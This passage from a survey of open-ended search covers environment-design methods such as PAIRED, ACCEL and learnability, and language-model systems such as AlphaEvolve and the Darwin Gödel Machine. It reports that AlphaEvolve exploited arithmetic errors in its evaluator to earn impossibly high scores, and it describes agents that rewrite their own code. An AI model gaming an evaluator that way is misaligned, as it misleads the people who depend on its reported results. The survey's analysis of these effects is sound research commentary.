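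However, Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a program optimises against it, because the program will find dull tasks that the model rates highly. They suggest correcting the model regularly with new human ratings. A model can also rate only a narrow range of things highly, as the foxes and soda cans in the Picbreeder replication showed.

A deeper objection is that nobody can recognise a stepping stone in advance. A judge saves computation by ruling things out, so any judge will sometimes discard the most valuable stepping stones. Most people who write about bread would have taken the baker's runny dough for a failed loaf. Natural evolution had no judge of interest, but it had billions of years and room for an enormous amount of waste.

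Faldor and colleagues are more optimistic. They could not find their system's environments online, although they can't rule out similar ones in the language model's training data. They also suggest that an archive full of new discoveries could lead the model beyond anything people have written about. This is plausible, because human culture grows similarly, but a run of 200 tasks about balls, bridges and deliveries is too short to test it.

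The limitation matters more for robustness than for invention. A search for new drinks or buildings loses little if it ignores results that people would find pointless. But a model of human interests seems an unlikely source of unknown unknowns, though it could still combine familiar things in ways no engineer had considered, as with the trailer full of traffic lights.

Enhanced POET's ranking of agents can detect a new kind of challenge that the language model would miss because nobody has a word for it, provided that the existing agents rank differently on it than on earlier challenges. Unlike the language model's ratings, though, the ranking doesn't measure whether the challenge is worth learning. A system could use both methods, for example by keeping some tasks that the language model rates as boring if they put the agents in an unusual order.

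## Tests of agents in environments they were not trained on

POET's walkers were specialists, so experiments with them could not show whether practising on invented problems prepares a single agent for problems from elsewhere. Related research trains one agent on a stream of generated environments, then tests it in held-out ones. The agent usually gets no practice in the test environment, unlike the six-legged robot, which could try several gaits after losing a leg.

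### How far a test is from training

The scale below orders held-out environments by how much they differ from the training environments, starting with the smallest difference. The example is an agent that has learned to find the exit in small simulated mazes.

| Distance from training | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New layouts | The arrangement of familiar parts | The walls are in different places |
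| Larger sizes | An amount goes beyond its range in training | The maze is four times as wide |
| New goals | What the agent has to achieve | It must collect two keys in order |
| New rules | How the world works | Doors lock behind the agent |
| A new domain | The whole kind of activity | It must drive on a public road |

The order reflects how much of the agent's learning should still apply, not how hard each test is. An agent that copes easily with a simple new rule may still fail in an intricate new layout. What varied during training also matters, because an agent that has practised under a million sets of rules may find another set routine. The tests that show most about how an agent will handle unforeseen situations are those that change something that never varied in training.

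### Building environments with an adversary

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted to prepare agents for conditions that their developers could not foresee. In *unsupervised environment design*, the developer supplies an environment but leaves some of its settings open, such as where the walls go in a maze, and a program chooses those settings during training. Each complete set of choices is called a *level*.

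The simplest program chooses at random, a method called *domain randomisation*. The levels vary widely, but randomly scattered blocks rarely form corridors, so the agent may never see anything like a proper maze. Another option is an adversary, a program that looks for levels on which the agent scores badly. It soon learns to make levels impossible by walling off the exit, so the agent learns nothing from them.

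Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developers want to train, and the *antagonist* attempts the same levels. The adversary earns more when the antagonist outscores the protagonist by a wider margin:

estimated regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

True regret is the gap between the return of the best possible policy and the protagonist's return. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so the estimate uses the antagonist's return instead. The table gives invented returns for three levels.

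| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exit is walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The exit is next to the start | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A corridor with several turns leads to the exit | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The adversary therefore gains nothing from impossible or trivial levels. In practice, both agents attempt each level several times, and the estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If the antagonist scores 8, 6 and 1 and the protagonist scores 5, 3 and 1, the estimate is 8 − 3 = 5.

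If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary also learns to build the easiest levels that the protagonist can't yet solve. Suppose the protagonist scores 0 in two mazes, while the antagonist scores 9 in the shorter one and 5 in the longer one. The shorter maze has the higher regret, so the adversary builds more like it until the protagonist learns to solve them, and then has to find harder ones.

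### What the regret theorem guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the protagonist follows a *minimax regret* policy, whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. If θ is a level and U(π, θ) is the return of policy π on it, the protagonist's policy π_P minimises

the maximum, over all levels θ and antagonist policies π_A, of U(π_A, θ) − U(π_P, θ)

Suppose policy A has a regret of 0 in open rooms and 5 in mazes, while policy B has a regret of 3 in both. If rooms and mazes are equally common, A's average regret is 2.5 and B's is 3, so ordinary training would favour A. Minimax regret favours B because its worst case is 3 instead of 5.

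A second theorem covers tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. If some policy succeeds on every solvable level, minimax regret selects a policy that does. This robustness doesn't depend on knowing how likely each level is.

The main theorem assumes a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It also assumes that the antagonist and adversary together are doing as well as they can against the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that programs that learn alongside each other may never reach such a state. The guarantee also covers only levels that the open settings can describe, which is a bigger limitation for unforeseen situations. If the settings are wall positions, the guarantee does not cover a maze with a slippery floor, even at equilibrium.

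### Results with an adversary

Dennis and colleagues trained agents in grids with blocks, then tested them in layouts that people had designed. They ran each training method five times and gave every resulting agent ten attempts at each test. The table shows the share of successful attempts in the two hardest layouts.

| Test layout | PAIRED | Adversary that minimises the score | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
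| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED also had a large advantage in a layout with 16 rooms. In easier tests that changed only the number of blocks, all the methods generally did well.

The hard tests are new layouts made of familiar blocks. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and Dennis and colleagues note that what it sees in PAIRED's levels resembles what it would see in a maze. Raising the success rate from 0% to 40% is a large improvement, but the agent still failed more often than it succeeded. PAIRED also trains an antagonist and an adversary, so giving each protagonist the same amount of practice would not equalise the total computation.

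In another experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When Dennis and colleagues then changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, PAIRED's agents performed better than those trained against an adversary that minimised their score. The tests varied these two properties but did not add a new kind of obstacle or task.

### Storing and editing useful levels

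Training the adversary turned out to be difficult. *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) does without one by generating random levels and storing the useful ones. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) sets out a version called robust PLR, which repeats these steps:

1. It decides at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. If it tries a new level, it lets the agent attempt the level without learning from it, and estimates the regret.
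3. It stores the new level if the estimate is among the highest so far.
4. If it replays a level, it favours those with high regret or an old estimate. It trains the agent on that level and updates the estimate.

The program's old estimates need checking because the agent has since changed. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the original Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which also trained the agent on the new random levels, had no robustness guarantee. Training only on stored levels restores the minimax-regret result, which again holds at equilibrium.

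When levels have a great many settings, random generation is unlikely to find good ones. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, introduced ACCEL, which makes small changes to stored levels and keeps the resulting levels that have high regret. In their maze experiments, ACCEL began with empty rooms, then added or removed blocks and moved the exit. As in POET, the stored levels work much like an archive of stepping stones, but ACCEL trains one agent for all the levels instead of a population of specialists.

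After 20,000 updates to the agent's network, ACCEL's agents scored almost perfectly on test mazes designed by people, counting only the middle half of the results. PLR's stayed below 80%. Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, giving them over 5,000 steps to reach the exit, about ten times as many as in training. ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed.

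The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping the left hand on the wall. This rule works in a maze of any size as long as the walls are connected, which explains how the agents could solve much larger mazes than they had trained in. Their success is good evidence of generalisation to larger mazes, but the rule would be of little use for most other goals.

### An obstacle that never appeared in training

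Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained agents on obstacle courses like POET's, but without stairs. They compared ACCEL with PLR and with ALP-GMM, a method that favours settings on which the agent's performance is changing. The table shows the share of successful attempts, averaged over ten training runs.

| Test course | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
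| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| High stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground together | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Stairs | 2% | 1% | 12% |

Stairs are a new type of obstacle, so this test is closer to a new kind of task than a larger maze is, though the walker still had the same body and goal of moving forward. ACCEL's agents did better than the others on stairs, but much worse than they did on stumps, gaps and rough ground.

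Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested ACCEL's agents on recreations of six very hard courses that POET had invented and solved. This was a useful test because a separate system had designed them. ACCEL's agents rarely succeeded, though in nine of the ten runs they solved at least one course at least once in 100 attempts. The comparison with POET was slightly unfair to them, because each of POET's walkers had trained on one exact course, while ACCEL's agents faced random variations with the same settings.

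In the mazes, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared agents trained with ACCEL, PLR or random levels after the same number of updates. ACCEL and PLR also run the agent on some levels without updating it, so they simulate more attempts than random training does. Their advantage might shrink if random training ran long enough to use the same amount of computation.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the details of training. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) modified PAIRED and tested it in car racing, mazes and walking. Their changes included a bonus that encouraged the adversary and both agents to vary their actions. The modified PAIRED performed about as well as the methods that store levels.

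### Whether the programs were measuring regret

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's forecasts of its own return. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the average over a level of

best return so far − forecast return

If the agent's best return is 10 and its average forecast is 4, the estimated regret is 6. But an agent that sees only a small part of a maze may forecast badly, and might keep forecasting 4 after it has learned to score 10 every time. The estimate would then stay at 6 even though the true regret was 0, and the program would keep training the agent on a level it had mastered.

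Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that this happens in practice. They used a simulated wheeled robot that senses nearby obstacles with a laser, and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC was unrelated to how much the robot could still learn from a level, and rose slightly with the robot's success rate. Another common estimate was only weakly related to how much the robot could still learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect poor forecasts are the cause.

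They proposed scoring levels by

learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A level scores 0.25 if the agent solves it half the time, 0.09 if it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 0 if it always or never succeeds. The factor p measures how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much room it has to improve.

By default, the method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and stores the 1,000 with the highest scores. The agent trains on an equal mixture of stored and new random levels for a while, and then the program builds a new store.

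To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and found the ones on which each agent did worst, for example the worst 1%. The agents then attempted these levels again, so that a few unlucky attempts would not distort the result. This tests robustness more strictly than an average does, because an agent can have a high average and still fail completely on a few levels.

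With a single robot, all the methods, including training on random levels, had similar average success rates, but the new method did better on the worst levels. When several robots shared a map, the established methods did no better than training on random levels, and the new method beat them all. In the standard maze environment, most methods did similarly well on human-designed layouts, but the new method was again the most reliable on the worst levels.

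The results count against the estimates of regret more than against regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues also ran an idealised version that trained only on solvable levels and ranked them by how often the agent failed, which is close to true regret in these tasks. With a single robot, it did about as well as the new method. When unsolvable levels were allowed, it did badly because it filled the training with them. The learnability score avoids that problem, but it currently applies only to tasks that end in success or failure and don't involve luck.

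The 10,000 test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they can test how reliably an agent handles rare layouts but not how it would handle a change the generator never makes.

### New goals and new rules

In 2021, DeepMind had already trained agents on a far more varied set of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment. The training covered about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, with varied goals as well as layouts. The agents earned some reward in nearly all the held-out tasks that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But an agent can earn some reward and still play badly.

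The 2023 agent AdA had several attempts to work out hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. On hand-written tasks it adapted about as quickly as people did. DeepMind credited this partly to a curriculum of tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The agents in these projects handled new goals and new rules, but the held-out tasks used the same building blocks as the training tasks. Rutherford and colleagues tested their method in XLand-Minigrid, a simpler, two-dimensional environment of this kind. It beat both random training and PLR, with the same computing time as PLR.

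Varying goals and layouts together produces many impossible combinations. For example, an agent can't open a red door in a building without doors. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, using instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". They applied PLR and ACCEL to pairs of instructions and levels, then tested the agents on 150 hand-designed problems.

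Some of these problems required more than following the instructions literally. In one, the agent had to carry keys to get through locked doors, though the instructions didn't mention keys. In another, it had to face a square without opening a certain locked door, because opening it would make the task impossible.

When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues chose instructions and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the problems in a large random test, while those trained with PLR and ACCEL did far better. The researchers then restricted the instructions to objects present in the level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Agents trained on random pairs now did as well as the others, solving about 91.6% of the hand-designed problems.

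This experiment matters for the robustness claim because choosing tasks adaptively helped mostly by discarding impossible ones. Once most random tasks were solvable, a broad random set prepared agents about as well as an adaptively chosen one. Adaptive selection could still save a lot of work when developers have no easy way to rule out impossible tasks.

The tests included new goals, but these were combinations of familiar instructions, such as going to an object or picking it up. Agents trained on more complex instructions, which could be completed in several ways, solved about 35% fewer of the hand-designed problems.

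### Opponents, weaknesses and limited practice

Other agents can also make a familiar environment unfamiliar. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which chooses an environment and an opponent together. An agent might find open fields the hardest environment on average and X the hardest opponent on average, but lose most badly to opponent Y in narrow corridors. A program that chose the environment and the opponent separately could miss this combination. MAESTRO's held-out tests used human-designed laser tag arenas and Formula 1 tracks for car racing, so they tested agents on new layouts.

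Samvelyan also uses quality diversity to look for weaknesses in agents after training. His method, MADRID, divides a simulated football pitch into 160 areas and stores game situations with the ball in different places. It changes these situations and keeps the ones in which a trained team does much worse than another policy would. One weakness it found involved the offside rule. This search is useful even if training on the results doesn't make agents more robust, because developers learn where an agent fails before they rely on it. However, it covers only situations that the simulator can produce.

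Most of this research assumes that an agent can train in as many environments as it needs, but Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) set a strict limit in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*. Their teaching program measures the agent's performance in a fixed set of evaluation environments and uses the results to pick the next training environment. Its reward is the agent's total improvement minus a penalty for uneven improvement, so gains of 2, 2 and 2 in three environments earn more than gains of 6, 0 and 0.

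Li and colleagues report that agents trained with their teaching program did better than agents trained with ACCEL, PAIRED or random levels in simulations of lunar landing, walking and mazes, with fewer training environments. They kept the test environments out of training, but generated them within the same three simulators. The limit on training environments excludes the work of preparing the teaching program, which involves training several agents. That work is worthwhile if developers will use the program for many agents.

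### Language models that write their own training environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write whole environments as code, as OMNI-EPIC (Faldor and colleagues) did. But in SPADE the same model then learns to solve the environments, and training in both roles updates the same network.

SPADE doesn't need an antagonist, because the designer writes a hint for each environment:

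estimated regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

In one puzzle about sound processing, the model averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the estimated regret was 0.35. If the model fails even with the hint, or succeeds without it, the estimate is close to 0. The instructions forbid hints that contain the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues mention one hint that still almost completely revealed the pattern the model had to find.

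Regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on difficulty and is highest when the model succeeds between 40% and 60% of the time. This difficulty term is similar to Rutherford and colleagues' learnability score, which peaks at a success rate of 50%.

Liu and colleagues trained three language models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on puzzle games and tested them on eight benchmarks kept out of training. Four consist of generated reasoning puzzles, and the other four cover competition mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the largest model's average score on each group of four.

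| Training environments | Reasoning puzzles | Mathematics, science and programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 62.2 |
| Fixed set written by the same model | 40.4 | 62.4 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| RLVE, a set of 400 that people built by hand | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| SPADE | 51.5 | 65.1 |

SPADE improved scores by about 13 points on the puzzles, which were the tests most like the training games, and by about 3 points on the others. When Liu and colleagues trained the model to use software tools instead, it gained 13.9 points on the benchmark whose tasks most resembled the generated environments, and 5.7 and 3.6 points on two others.

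The model had already learned a great deal of mathematics, science and programming before it practised on SPADE's puzzle games, as its earlier scores show. SPADE also based the games on thousands of mathematical and scientific documents. The model's results on science questions are therefore better evidence that varied practice strengthens existing abilities than that it prepares a model for an unfamiliar domain.

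The comparison with fixed sets is useful, particularly because RLVE is broad and adjusts its own difficulty. Liu and colleagues ran SPADE and its main fixed-set rivals for 400 training iterations each, but SPADE also writes new environments and plays them with hints, so the amount of computation may still have differed. For SPADE and the GPT-5.5 set, the researchers also chose which version of the model to report by its scores on the benchmarks themselves, which probably inflates both results a little.

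Further experiments with the largest model suggest that the gain came from both varying the environments and matching them to what the model could learn. Without the documents, the designer produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row, and the average over all eight benchmarks fell from 58.3 to 53.5. Another version kept the documents but neither trained the designer nor let it use a memory of earlier environments. Its environments were as varied as those of the full system, but the model's average fell to 40.5, below the 50.2 it had before any of this training.

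### Which comparisons are still missing

For five of these experiments, the table lists the test that differed most from the training environments and how the method was compared with training on random or fixed tasks.

| Experiment | Most distant test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues | Human-designed layouts, and changed mass and friction | Random levels in the mazes, without counting the extra networks |
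| ACCEL, by Parker-Holder and colleagues | Much larger mazes, and stairs | Random levels in the mazes, with equal updates but less simulation |
| Learnability, by Rutherford and colleagues | New sets of rules from a familiar family | Random levels, with the new method's computing time matched to PLR |
| Instructions and levels, by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | New combinations of familiar instructions | Random pairs, which did as well once most were solvable |
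| SPADE, by Liu and colleagues | Science and programming after training on games | Fixed sets, with equal iterations |

None of these experiments combined a broad random set of tasks, equal total computation and a test that changed something training had never varied. Parker-Holder and colleagues came closest to such a test with stairs, but that comparison did not include random training. A fair experiment would also need mostly solvable random tasks, because otherwise the adaptive method could win just by throwing out the impossible ones.

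## Search driven by language models in mathematics, code and design

SPADE trained a language model on environments that the model itself had written. Several other recent systems use a language model, without such training, to rewrite artefacts from an archive. Researchers have applied these systems to mathematics, software and business decisions. The results are mainly evidence about whether open-ended search is a general method of invention, but some experiments also tested its discoveries on unfamiliar tasks.

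### The shared loop

Most of these systems repeat the same four steps:

1. The program takes one or more artefacts from the archive and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a changed version, or combines several artefacts into one.
3. An evaluator scores the result. The evaluator may be a short program, a set of test questions or another language model.
4. The program stores the result if it is good enough, or different enough from what the archive already holds.

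Two parts of this loop come from open-ended search. The archive keeps artefacts even when they are not the best so far, so the search can return to them later. The artefacts are also usually code or text, so there is no obvious limit to what the model can write.

As in ordinary optimisation, someone usually decides what counts as a good result before the search starts, and the evaluator applies that standard throughout. A program that searches for better ways to pack circles into a square may find ingenious methods, but it will never switch to a different problem.

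### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. Users supply a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores each program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve's archive of programs balances these scores against variety in features such as length and complexity. The archive does this with MAP-Elites, the method that collected gaits for the six-legged robot, or with separate "islands" of programs.

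AlphaEvolve works in many domains. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication. Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what AlphaEvolve can do. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems. Most of them involve finding an object that is extreme in some way, such as a ruler with the fewest marks needed to measure every whole-number length from 1 to n. Marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 are enough for every length up to 6. Mathematicians compare such rulers by squaring the number of marks and dividing by n, and a smaller result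 is better. For this ruler, the result is 16/6, or about 2.67.

Georgiev and colleagues usually asked the language model for a program that searches for an object, rather than for the object itself. They gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A language model is slow, but a single program it writes can test millions of candidates. Programs that explore widely may do best early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments may do best near the end.

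The method works best when the score rewards small improvements. In three dimensions, 12 balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. To find such arrangements in 11 dimensions, the team added up how far the balls overlapped and searched for a total of zero, so an arrangement that almost fitted scored better than one that fitted badly. A score that recorded only whether the balls fitted would have rated all failed arrangements equally, giving the search no guidance towards a solution.

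### Results on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known results for most of the problems and improved on several. The table shows three improvements and the help the team gave AlphaEvolve.

| Problem | Previous record | AlphaEvolve | Help from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 | A score based on overlaps |
| Rulers, by marks squared over length (less is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Code for a known type of ruler |
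| Highest point of a function's overlap with its mirror image (less is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | A description of a known optimisation method |

Without the code, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record for rulers. Some improvements were also tiny. The best known bound for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for example, fell from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

Conventional methods were sometimes competitive. On another problem about overlapping functions, AlphaEvolve quickly raised a bound from 0.889 to 0.896, but two mathematicians independently reached 0.902 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it also found gradient-based methods, added some tricks of its own and reached 0.961.

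The team also reported failures. When they asked AlphaEvolve for a general recipe for overlapping thin triangles to cover as little area as possible, its recipes did worse than a published one until the team suggested starting from it. In a different problem, AlphaEvolve found much better sets once the team told it what size was possible, without telling it how to build them.

On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve repeatedly proposed highly irregular functions that earned impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's arithmetic. The researchers concluded that the design of the evaluator strongly affects the quality of the results.

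### What the mathematicians counted as new

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found, because working out the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too long. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new insight. In the terms of Banzhaf and colleagues, most of these results are variation, because a better ruler, for example, still fits the existing definition of a ruler.

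One of AlphaEvolve's constructions gave sets of points in a four-dimensional grid that contain a line in every direction. It matched a published construction except in one three-dimensional slice of the grid. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the publication, but it could have been in the language model's training data.

The system's less successful constructions could also be useful. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but very complicated set. The team simplified it by hand and found a better one, which led to a separate paper by Tao. AlphaEvolve's set was a stepping stone, but people recognised its value and developed it further.

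How much work people have to put in is unclear. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, and they found that experts in the subject always got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's users therefore supply more than a score, and they may learn what they want only by seeing the search go wrong.

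It is also unclear how much the evolutionary part contributes. Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of parallel processes and the choice of language model. Running more processes found good results sooner but cost more in total, and a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one on an easy problem. Neither test isolates the effect of the archive, which would require giving the same language model the same number of attempts without letting it build on earlier programs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that general-purpose models had also solved many open problems by 2026, so an archive isn't the only route to new mathematics.

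### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs for its users, but the part that proposes the improvements stays the same. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

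Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and the code that determines how the agent uses it, such as its tools for reading and editing files. The search started with one simple agent and repeated these steps:

1. It chose an agent from the archive.
2. The agent examined records of its own performance on programming tasks and proposed a new feature.
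3. The agent added that feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The program tested the new agent and stored it if it could still edit code.

The search favoured agents with high scores and few offspring. If an agent's chance of being chosen were simply proportional to its score divided by its number of offspring, an agent with a score of 20% and two offspring would be twice as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 40% and eight offspring. In the real system, every agent in the archive kept some chance of being chosen, so the search could always return to an old design.

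After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best agent from a separate run scored 38%, up from 14%. The Polyglot scores came from the 50 tasks that had guided the search, however, and the same agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the apparent gain probably came from picking an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

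The changes were sensible engineering. The agents began to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, to attempt a task several times, and to have a language model choose the best attempt. Programmers already use similar methods, but the system found them without anyone specifying them.

### Whether the archive made the difference

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In one, the starting agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved. This version improved early on and then levelled off. The other had no archive and always modified the most recent working agent. It also did worse than the full system on both benchmarks.

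The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent supports the idea of stepping stones. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents, after rounds 4 and 56. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

Still, the version without an archive was a weak baseline, because after one bad change it had to build on a worse agent. A stronger baseline would always return to the best agent so far, which would avoid this problem without keeping a varied archive. Zhang and colleagues also report that one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so repeating the comparison enough times to rule out luck would be slow.

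They then tested the evolved agents in conditions that had played no part in the search. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
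| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that had evolved on Polyglot. An agent that had evolved only on Python tasks also did well in other languages. These are good results on held-out tasks, but the tasks all involve programming, and a better file-editing tool should help with any of them. The tests also compare the evolved agents with the simple agent they started from. To show that an open-ended search produces agents that transfer better, someone would have to run the same tests on the best agents from a search without an archive.

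The agents also could not change the search procedure, which picked parents and ran the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that make the procedure for self-modification editable as well, and calls them fully open-ended. That description is too strong if people still choose the tasks that decide which changes survive. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This measure is closer to the idea of a stepping stone than an agent's own score is, but the program has to produce some descendants before it can estimate it.

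### Evolving models together with their tasks

AC/DC, the system by Dai and colleagues, evolves language models and tasks together instead of using a fixed set of problems. A large language model writes the tasks. It makes a task harder if most of the evolving models can solve it and easier if few can, or it replaces the task with a new variant. Another model rejects tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.

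The program creates new models by merging existing ones. It starts with several versions of one base model, each trained for a different specialty, and records how far each parameter in a version differs from its value in the base. To make a child, it adds a weighted mix of the parents' differences to the base. If a parameter is 1.0 in the base, 1.2 in one parent and 0.9 in the other, an equal mix gives 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. The program then adds some random noise. Making a child this way requires no further training.

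At the end of the search, the program selects a team of three or eight models that together solve the most tasks the program has invented. Dai and colleagues tested these teams on standard benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming that the search had not used. They mainly measured *coverage*, the share of questions that at least one model in the team answers correctly. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams' coverage was, averaged over four families of models.

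| Compared with | Team of three | Team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Three hand-picked specialists, one answer each | +3.99% | not compared |
| One general model, answering as often as the team | +2.45% | +2.04% |
| One much larger model, answering once | +2.68% | +10.19% |
| GPT-4o, answering once | −4.52% | +2.99% |

Giving more answers greatly raises coverage. If eight people guess at random on a four-option question, there is a 90% chance that at least one is right, compared with 25% for a single guesser. The last two rows are therefore poor evidence that the team knows more than the larger models.

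The second row is a much fairer comparison, but most of its gain comes from one family, an early DeepSeek model. In the other three families, evolved teams beat an ordinary model asked the same question several times by an average of only about 0.1% for teams of three and 0.4% for teams of eight.

In practice, someone also has to pick one answer from the team's suggestions. When Dai and colleagues tested this with the Qwen2 family, the teams did slightly better than the general model answering repeatedly but worse than the single larger model. Coverage rose as the search went on, which is encouraging for the claim about invention. But every child is a blend of existing models with a little noise, so merging may mostly redistribute abilities the parents already had.

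### Searching for reasons and for research problems

Ishida and colleagues apply the loop to decisions in which the options are fixed but the possible reasons for choosing one are unlimited. Their system, QD-Rec, recommends companies to buy, customers to approach, or papers and books to read. A manufacturer, for example, might want to buy the same supplier for its patents, its factory or its customers.

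QD-Rec picks an item that looks promising or is unlike those already in the archive, and a language model writes a reason for choosing it. A second model compares the resulting item with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. The item is added if it is novel or if it beats its nearest neighbour in a blind comparison. Ishida and colleagues gave each method 1,000 evaluations per run, and QD-Rec had the highest average quality and the largest archive in most settings. For children's books, they measured quality by readers' ratings, which are more convincing than ratings from another model. The size of the archive is weaker evidence, because a language model determined which items counted as novel.

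In *DiscoGen*, the problems themselves vary. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built this program to generate research tasks for AI agents, such as inventing a better way to train an image classifier. Each task combines a field, the parts of the algorithm that the agent may change, some datasets to work with and others that stay hidden until the end. With m changeable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, a field contains

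number of tasks = 6b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 6 comes from three possible goals and two starting points. The next factor is the number of ways to choose at least one changeable part, and the last is the number of ways to split the datasets, some of which may go unused. Two parts, three datasets and one version of the code give 6 × 3 × 12 = 216 tasks. Six parts and ten datasets give over 21 million. But people wrote every part and collected every dataset, so even a large number of tasks may not include any new kind of problem.

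Algorithms that agents developed in DiscoGen often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the ones they had worked with. Goldie and colleagues also tuned an agent's instructions on different numbers of randomly chosen tasks. Instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better, even in fields left out of the tuning. Broad random variety helped without an open-ended search to choose the tasks, as it did for the agents that followed instructions in random buildings.

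### Whether language models keep having the same ideas

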